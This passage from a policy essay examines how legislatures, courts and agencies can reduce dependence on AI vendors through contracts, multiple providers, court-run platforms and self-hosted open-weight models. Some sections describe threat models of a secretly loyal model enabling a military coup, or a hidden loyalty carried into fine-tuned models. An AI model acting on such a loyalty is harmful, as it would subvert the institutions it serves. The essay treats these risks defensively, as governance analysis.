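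*'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) collected reactions to the clause. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, thought it was a clear improvement on earlier drafts, with less room for political misuse, but still saw "a little bit of room" for an official to coerce a vendor. Buying from several providers is a poor defense against such coercion because the same clause applies to all of them. An official who wanted models to treat a subject differently could ask every company at once.

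The branches could reduce this risk by using GSA's prices but writing their own terms. They would then lose some of the simplicity of having a single buyer, and a small legislative office may not have a lawyer who can negotiate with OpenAI.

### Independent providers for critical systems

The best-known recommendation to use several providers addresses a more extreme risk, that of a coup. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* advises governments to buy AI for critical systems, particularly military ones, from multiple independent providers. If copies of one model replaced much of an army, a secret loyalty in that model would be enough to make them all support a coup.

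With several providers, whoever planted the loyalty would control only some of the systems, and the rest could resist. Forethought doesn't consider this sufficient, because coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening. It therefore also recommends that no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

The case for separate providers in civilian government is similar. If the model that drafts regulations has a secret loyalty, a legislature and a court that use models from other companies have a better chance of noticing what it does. Using three providers instead of one, however, makes it more likely that somebody has compromised at least one of them, and less likely that the compromised one controls everything. That trade is worth making if the other branches can stop the damage in time, but not if a single compromised branch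 can do irreversible harm, as an army can.

Having several providers available helps only if staff compare their models. A secretly loyal model that is available in all three branches can act on that loyalty in any office that uses no other model.

### Too few companies, and shared parts beneath them

In August 2025, GSA added three leading American AI products to its catalogue: Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT (GSA (2025)). That is just enough for each branch to use a different provider. If the branches had done so and the agencies had been using Claude alone in February 2026, the president's ban would have forced the agencies onto a provider that Congress or the courts were using. Under Vought's rules, agencies must also buy American AI as far as the law allows, which limits their choices further.

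The three companies' models also differ in what they do well, and their ranking changes. A branch with the weakest model would be less able to check the other branches, and its staff would have a reason to abandon the arrangement whenever another company released a better one.

Branches that buy from different companies may still end up using the same model. For example, the agencies might use ChatGPT, the House Copilot and the courts CoCounsel. Copilot can use models from OpenAI or Anthropic, and CoCounsel uses Claude for at least part of its work, so the House may share a model with one of the other branches without knowing which. A branch could ask its vendors to name the model behind each answer, but a vendor can make only limited promises about a model it doesn't control. BSA, a software industry group, raised this objection to GSA's clause, arguing that most of the clause's requirements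 concern measures that only the model's original developer can take.

Agencies sometimes acquire AI without setting out to buy it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that some agencies awarded contracts to obtain AI, while in other cases industry introduced it (GAO, 2026). A branch that chose its main provider carefully could still come to depend on a second one through an upgrade to software it already had.

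Different models may also run on the same cloud service. Suppose the 5% for each provider includes 1% of the time when a cloud that all three use is down. The formula for shared errors works here too:

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0404³ ≈ 1%

Each provider is still unavailable 5% of the time, but all three are now down together for almost four days a year instead of an hour. To get the full benefit of pooling, a government would have to check where each model runs as well as who made it.

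Most of those clouds rely on chips from one company, Nvidia. In *AI in Government*, the blogger prue (2025) warns that a flaw in the chips' built-in software could disable several providers' models at once. prue proposes returning to a US military policy from the 1960s to the 1980s that required at least two factories to be able to make each critical electronic part. This policy would help maintain supply if one factory shut down, but two factories working from the same design would both reproduce its faults.

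### Habits and costs

Adding a second provider now costs less. GSA's agreement with OpenAI has no platform fee, minimum order or spending commitment, and Wilkinson reported that Anthropic's has no minimum purchase. A court could keep both available and pay for the second only when it used it. Google's flat price of $0.47 per agency now runs until February 28, 2027 (Will), so agencies can get discounts from all three companies at once.

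Using several providers also takes more work. Each one needs a security review, a contract, staff training and connections to the office's files. In a GAO review of how 24 agencies buy cloud services, 11 reported that using several vendors raised technical problems, such as getting their systems to work together. Someone also has to keep the backup current. The State Department had a second supplier when it lost Claude, but the OpenAI model it turned to was already old.

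Habit may be harder to overcome than cost. Jessica Tillipman, an expert on government procurement at George Washington University, said at the August webinar that she would "weep" if she had to destroy the Claude account that holds her projects. In a research paper that FedScoop quotes, she argues that an agency switching providers has to undo the dependence built up over months of use, as well as pay for another product. She wants agencies to negotiate exit terms while they still have bargaining power, and to "build the capacity to walk away".

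Even if all three branches can choose among several providers, they can come to rely mostly on the same one without anyone changing a contract. OpenAI already receives most of the identifiable AI spending by House offices. If agencies and judges came to prefer ChatGPT as strongly, most AI use in all three branches would depend on one company. A list of approved products would not reveal this because it does not show how much each product is used. Each branch could reveal it by publishing the number of requests sent to each company's models, without disclosing what its staff had asked.

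Staff habits can also undermine the use of separate providers. A Senate aide who is allowed to use only Gemini but prefers Claude can open a personal account. FedScoop cites a Thomson Reuters study in which 27% of government professionals reported using AI tools that their organization had not approved. Every such personal account gives a company access to a branch it was not supposed to reach, outside any terms the branch has negotiated.

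Regular practice would help with both problems. An office could do its ordinary work on the second provider's model for a week every few months. Staff would learn which instructions, files and routines work only with the first provider, and how long a real switch would take. The clerk in the water example could also spend some of that week reading filings without a model, the only backup that no company can withdraw.

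### Errors that every provider shares

Buying from several providers protects best against dangers that start inside one company or with an order against it, such as a cut-off or a deliberate slant. It protects much less against errors and preferences that the companies' models share. At the correlations measured so far, if three branches switched from one shared model to three different ones, the share of faults that all three miss would fall from about 8% to about 4.5%. With independent reviews, it would be 0.1%. If models generally favor model-written text, as the evidence suggests, the tenants' handwritten objection would be at the same disadvantage with every company's model.

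Pooling providers also lets a single office put the same question to several models and notice when their answers differ on the meaning of a word like "prompt". If each office had its own provider, it would see only that provider's answer, and the difference might not be discovered until the water company sued.

Agreement between models is harder to interpret. Suppose the clerk has a second company's model summarize the filings. The new summary may include the tenants' objection, which would make the extra few minutes worthwhile. But it may also omit the objection, and the clerk would then have two matching summaries and less reason than before to open the tenants' filing.

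## Models controlled by each branch

A branch can also take over some of the work that AI companies now do for it. The table lists four ways to do this, ordered from least to most control.

| Arrangement | What the branch controls | What still comes from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Better contract terms | What the provider may do with the branch's text, and how much warning it must give of changes | The model, the product and the machines that run them |
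| Its own platform for commercial models | The software staff use, their accounts, the usage rules and the records | The models and the machines that run them |
| An open-weight model on its own machines | The software, the stored text and the choice of version | The model's original training |
| A model it trains | The software, the machines and at least part of the training | Usually a starting model, and often the engineers |

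### Contracts and a court-run platform

Better contract terms require little beyond lawyers' time. Besides zero data retention, Ho and Martin want courts to bar providers from training on judges' text, letting employees read it freely, or profiling its writers. They also want notice of security incidents and significant model changes. The clerk in the water example would then learn of an update before it arrived, but the court could not refuse it. A contract also could not have kept Anthropic's newest models running during the June 2026 export controls.

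The federal courts are poorly organized to demand such terms. In Law360's *How 3 Courts Are Approaching AI Adoption*, Judge Xavier Rodriguez of Texas describes them as having "basically 94 independent IT departments", one for each district. Ho and Martin think the judiciary should negotiate as a single customer, though they admit even its combined spending might be small compared with that of a mid-sized company with engineers.

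Ho and Martin's main proposal is an AI "playground", a platform that the judiciary runs and that offers models from several companies. A judge could put the same question to each model and compare the answers, sources and intermediate steps. The platform would record which model and version produced each answer, but the models would stay in the cloud, where their providers could still retire them. Ho and Martin would allow only public records at first, so judges could learn where the models fail before relying on them in live cases.

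Stanford University runs a platform like this, a lightly modified version of the free chat program LibreChat, for nearly 40,000 students, faculty and staff. Running it takes one or two full-time engineers, a part-time employee and some contractors, and the models cost tens of thousands of dollars a month. A bill of $40,000 a month would be about a dollar per person. Judges who upload whole case files would cost more than students who ask short questions, but a national judiciary could afford it.

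Judges already have legal research products, so a platform is worthwhile only if it offers something better. Ho and Martin's tests suggest that it would. When they looked for every federal crime in the US Code, Westlaw's AI survey tool found fewer than half as many provisions as Google's Gemini Deep Research and listed 121 that do not exist. In August 2026 they used the Westlaw tool to compare ten states' laws on open meetings. For Pennsylvania it analyzed a law on municipal pensions, and for Tennessee it gave no answer. Claude Fable 5 also made mistakes, but it did substantially better on at least seven of the ten states.

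### New Jersey's two assistants

New Jersey's courts already run their own tool on an outside company's model. Judge Michael Blee, who heads the courts' administration, told Law360 that it combines a "public LLM engine" with the judiciary's own protected infrastructure. Staff upload internal documents and ask questions about them, and only people with a court login can use it. Eleven people tried it in early 2025, and it now has more than 2,000 users.

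The state's executive has a separate assistant, launched in July 2024. The New Jersey Office of Innovation's *NJ AI Assistant* reports that more than 4,000 state employees were using it within two months. The assistant also relies on an outside model and has filters that block potentially harmful questions and answers. The courts built their own assistant. If judges had used the executive's instead, the executive would have decided which of their questions to block and might have held the records of what they asked.

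They may still have shared a dependency. Neither Blee nor the Office of Innovation names the model, so a lawyer reading their accounts could not tell whether a judge and an agency were using the same one.

### Open-weight models on a branch's own machines

A court that runs an open-weight model itself has its own copy, so an order to the developer can't take the model away. The developer can't update or retire that copy, and it can't read the clerk's questions if the machine has no outside connection. Years later, an appeals court could load the same version, ask it a hundred times what the word "prompt" means, and count how often it answers "24 hours."

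A working group's report for France's lower house, the Assemblée nationale (2026), estimated that hosting an open-weight model that could handle internal documents would cost about €150,000 a year, plus the salary of one computer specialist. The chamber has about 2,600 deputies and assistants, so hosting would cost less than €60 per person per year. AI tools from legal publishers often cost several hundred to more than a thousand euros per user per year.

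Ho and Martin doubt that US courts could manage a system on their own premises, and point out that South Korea's has cost more than $7 million. But South Korea commissioned a specialized model, while the French figure is for running an existing one. The French estimate is preliminary and assumes rented servers, so another company would still be involved. Even so, it suggests that cost is a much weaker objection to running a model than to developing one.

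The Assembly already divides its transcription work this way. It transcribes public meetings with a cloud service and internal meetings with Whisper, an open-weight speech model from OpenAI, on a secure server in France. A legislature or court could do the same with language models, using a commercial one for published laws and its own for confidential drafts.

The main drawback is quality, because the best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. Ho and Martin thought in August that the gap was closing, citing Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, but they were unsure whether this would last. A few months matter little for a task that last year's models could already do, but they matter more if the water company's lawyers write their arguments with the best model available and the court checks them with a weaker one.

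Specialized training may narrow the gap in law. In *Meet Thomson*, Thomson Reuters reports that it trained an open-source model on its legal publications, and that the resulting model competes with leading closed models on legal tests and costs a fraction as much to run. But a court that uses it through CoCounsel would gain none of the control described above. Thomson Reuters advertises that it alone determines how the model is trained, where it runs and how it behaves.

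Staff may also reject a model that is only slightly worse. The Assembly surveyed its deputies and their assistants in March 2026, and about one in six gave usable answers. Of those who used AI, 63% used ChatGPT and 18% used Le Chat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral. According to the report, people usually chose Le Chat for sovereignty, not performance. One person told interviewers that if the Assembly had to choose between performance and security, it would choose performance. The chamber's own model would not protect a confidential draft that an assistant pasted into ChatGPT instead.

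Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. The chairs of two US House committees called American companies' growing use of them a security risk, as the news site The Record reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026). A court that ran such a model offline would not send its files to China, but it would still rely on training it could not fully inspect. In Finke and Casper's tests, DeepSeek's models were somewhat lenient toward DeepSeek, and running a model on a court's own server would not remove that kind of bias. However, excluding Chinese models leaves fewer good ones and makes it more likely that two branches will pick the same one.

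### South Korea's court model

In January 2025 a committee advising South Korea's chief justice recommended that the judiciary develop its own models to protect trial data, as MLex's *Let's build own AI models for courts, South Korea panel advises* (2025) reported. That July the Supreme Court signed a four-year contract worth 14.5 billion won (roughly $10 million at the time) with a group of companies led by the telecommunications firm KT.

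The court opened a pilot version in February 2026. A judge enters a question, and the system identifies the legal issues, searches for relevant material and writes a summary, with the precedents and statutes beside it for the judge to check. The material includes court rulings, statutes, practical manuals and legal commentaries. According to The Korea Times' *AI expected to streamline dockets, reduce backlogs in Korean courts*, the system covers every ruling since 2013. The next phase is to summarize the complaints and briefs in individual cases, as the clerk does in the water example. Later versions may check draft rulings for logical errors.

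The court's stated aim is security and independence. Choi (2026), in *"AI to Assist Judges"... Court Pilots AI Trial Support System*, reports that the system runs inside the judiciary's network and doesn't rely on commercial language models. However, a commercial company, KT, is building it. Asia Business Daily's *KT Embarks on 14.5 Billion KRW "Supreme Court AI Platform" Project* describes the legal technology in KT's winning bid as based on the company's own general-purpose model. The court can choose the legal documents and keep its files in-house, but any tendencies from KT's original training may remain.

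*KT, Supreme Court 'AI Platform for Supporting Court Work' Construction* (Chang, 2025) reports that KT also plans to use the court project as a starting point for selling AI based on the same model to public bodies and businesses. If a ministry bought it, the executive and the courts would have separate systems derived from the same model.

### Whose independence the French amendment model serves

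In 2023 the French finance ministry adapted Meta's Llama model to summarize amendments to bills, and called the result LLaMandement. Its developers were mainly trying to help the officials who prepare ministers for debates in Parliament, although Schneier and Sanders describe it as tailored to help Parliament.

These officials have only a few hours to deal with thousands of amendments. They send each one to the right office, look for similar amendments, and write a note with a summary and the government's response, which the minister takes into the chamber (Gesnouin, Tannier and colleagues, *LLaMandement*, 2024). Simpler software handles the sorting and the search for similar texts, and LLaMandement writes the summaries. Deputies filed about 5,400 amendments to the 2024 finance bill. According to a 2024 report by the French Sénat, the upper house, the tool could summarize them all in about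 ten minutes, and two people had done most of the development in under six months.

The ministry trained the model on 15,397 amendments, each paired with a summary that an official had written for a minister. Ten of its tax drafters then rated summaries of 30 other amendments without knowing who or what had written each summary. Summaries by people averaged 16.5 out of 20, and LLaMandement's averaged 15.1. A much larger version of Llama, with no special training but some examples in its instructions, averaged 15.5. The ratings varied too much for these small differences to mean much. They also reflected what the ministry's own drafters considered a good summary.

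The developers wanted neutral summaries that separate an amendment's legal content from its political message. A minister's adviser mainly needs to know what an amendment would change, but a deputy deciding whether to support it may care just as much about the sponsors' argument. For example, one rejected amendment would have raised the tax-free allowance that employers can give staff who cycle or carpool to work from €800 to €1,000 a year. Its sponsors argued that the higher allowance would encourage cleaner travel.

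LLaMandement therefore made the executive more independent of AI companies but did much less for Parliament, although the ministry published the model and its training data, so a chamber could have downloaded them. The Senate's report pointed out that handling amendments is a minor matter for the tax administration but a major one for Parliament.

In October 2025, the Assembly introduced its own tool for summarizing amendments in one sentence, two years after the ministry first used its model, LLaMandement, on a finance bill. The tool processes 60 amendments a minute, and Assembly staff use the summaries to prepare for meetings with the ministries. If the Assembly had adopted LLaMandement instead, both sides would have come to those meetings with summaries from a model the ministry had trained.

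Both chambers' reports cast doubt on training. The Senate report found that newer general models, with no special training, summarized amendments better than LLaMandement. The Assembly report ruled out creating a model and judged that retraining one on the chamber's data would be very expensive and achieve little compared with writing better instructions. Thomson Reuters' results support training, but the company has decades of edited legal material and a business that can pay for the work. For a parliament, the French experience favors running someone else's model over training one.

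The Assembly faces a similar choice over video meetings. The executive's digital directorate offers members a secure tool, but the Assembly, which is supposed to check the executive, does not control it. The report acknowledges that this may be a problem for the separation of powers, and weighs it against the risk that members will otherwise settle on Zoom or Microsoft Teams, which are run by American companies. Until the Assembly has its own tool, its members must depend on either the executive or these companies.

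### Shared ancestors, small staffs and other people's money

Suppose a legislature adapts Llama using its past bills and a court adapts Llama using its past judgments. The two models have different names and run on different machines, and no company can switch them off. But both contain what Llama learned in its original training, including its blind spots and any hidden loyalty.

The ministry's method changed only about 0.4% of the model's parameters. A change that small can still have a large effect on the task the model was trained on, but training it to summarize tax amendments is unlikely to correct a tendency to interpret "prompt" as 24 hours. Two branches that want to avoid sharing blind spots need to start from different models, and even that helps only somewhat, since models from different companies share many errors.

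A branch also needs people who can run the system. Ho and Martin note that US courts are short of technical staff and struggle with more basic tasks, such as managing documents. In parliaments, elected members are also free to choose their own tools, which leaves IT departments structurally weak, according to the Fondation Jean-Jaurès (2026), a French think tank. A French deputy can give assistants laptops that the Assembly doesn't supervise and connect any AI tool to them. So a chamber can offer its members a model but has little power to make them use it.

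Paul Drutz-Hannahs, the federal courts' AI pilot lead, argued in FedScoop's *U.S. court system eyeing AI use cases for access to justice* (2025) that decentralization lets a single district court try something quickly and others learn from it. Decentralization also reduces the risk, which worries Schneier and Sanders, that every court will depend on one product. But a small court may have nobody who can maintain a server, while a judiciary-wide team could do it for every court.

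A court that trains its own model could depend less on an AI company but more on the legislature for money. Congress decides how much the federal courts may spend, and could cut the funds for their AI system after a ruling it disliked. This resembles the hold over judges' salaries that Madison criticized in Pennsylvania. A court might be able to pay for a server and one specialist from its ordinary budget, but a $10 million project would probably need approval from the legislators whose laws the court reviews.

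### What a branch would need

A branch that wanted real independence would have to choose its own model and be able to replace it. The Assembly's report recommends designing systems so that the chamber can connect to a competing model without much difficulty, in case a tool disappears, falls behind or gets new owners. No other branch should be able to veto the choice, even if it helps negotiate the price.

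The branch would also write the model's standing instructions. In a court, these might require the model to list every party's arguments before summarizing any of them. A legislature is harder to serve because its members want different things. One person at the Assembly wanted a separate profile for each deputy's team, or 577 "little Geminis". If the majority party controlled a single set of instructions, the chamber might be independent of the executive while the opposition depended on the majority.

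Logs raise a similar problem. A branch needs them to find out what a model told its staff, but they also reveal what individual judges and legislators were thinking. The National Center for State Courts' *AI Sandbox offers a testing ground for judges and court staff* describes a practice platform that automatically saves every chat, which is one reason to enter only public information. On a platform for real cases, a chief judge or administrator with access to every chat could read a colleague's doubts about a draft opinion. The Assembly's report calls for any shared model to keep each user's data separate. A court could likewise let judges keep their own logs and let others read them only under a written rule.

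Testing can be simple. A court could take 100 closed cases, have experienced clerks list every argument the parties made, and count how many each model leaves out of its summaries. It could repeat the test before every update and keep the cases secret so that developers couldn't train on them. Such a test might have revealed that a model tends to drop points like the tenants' objection, which a general legal benchmark or a test an executive agency designed for its own work might have missed.

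Finally, staff must still be able to do the work without the model. The New Jersey Judiciary limits judges and their staff to certain uses of AI, such as gathering and organizing information at an early stage. Some of the Assembly's interviewees feared losing their ability to analyze and summarize, and one warned of intellectual laziness. Lee Ho-sun, a law professor at Kookmin University in Seoul, told The Korea Times that judges may check the system's output carefully at first but gradually stop. That could happen just as easily with a model the court owns.
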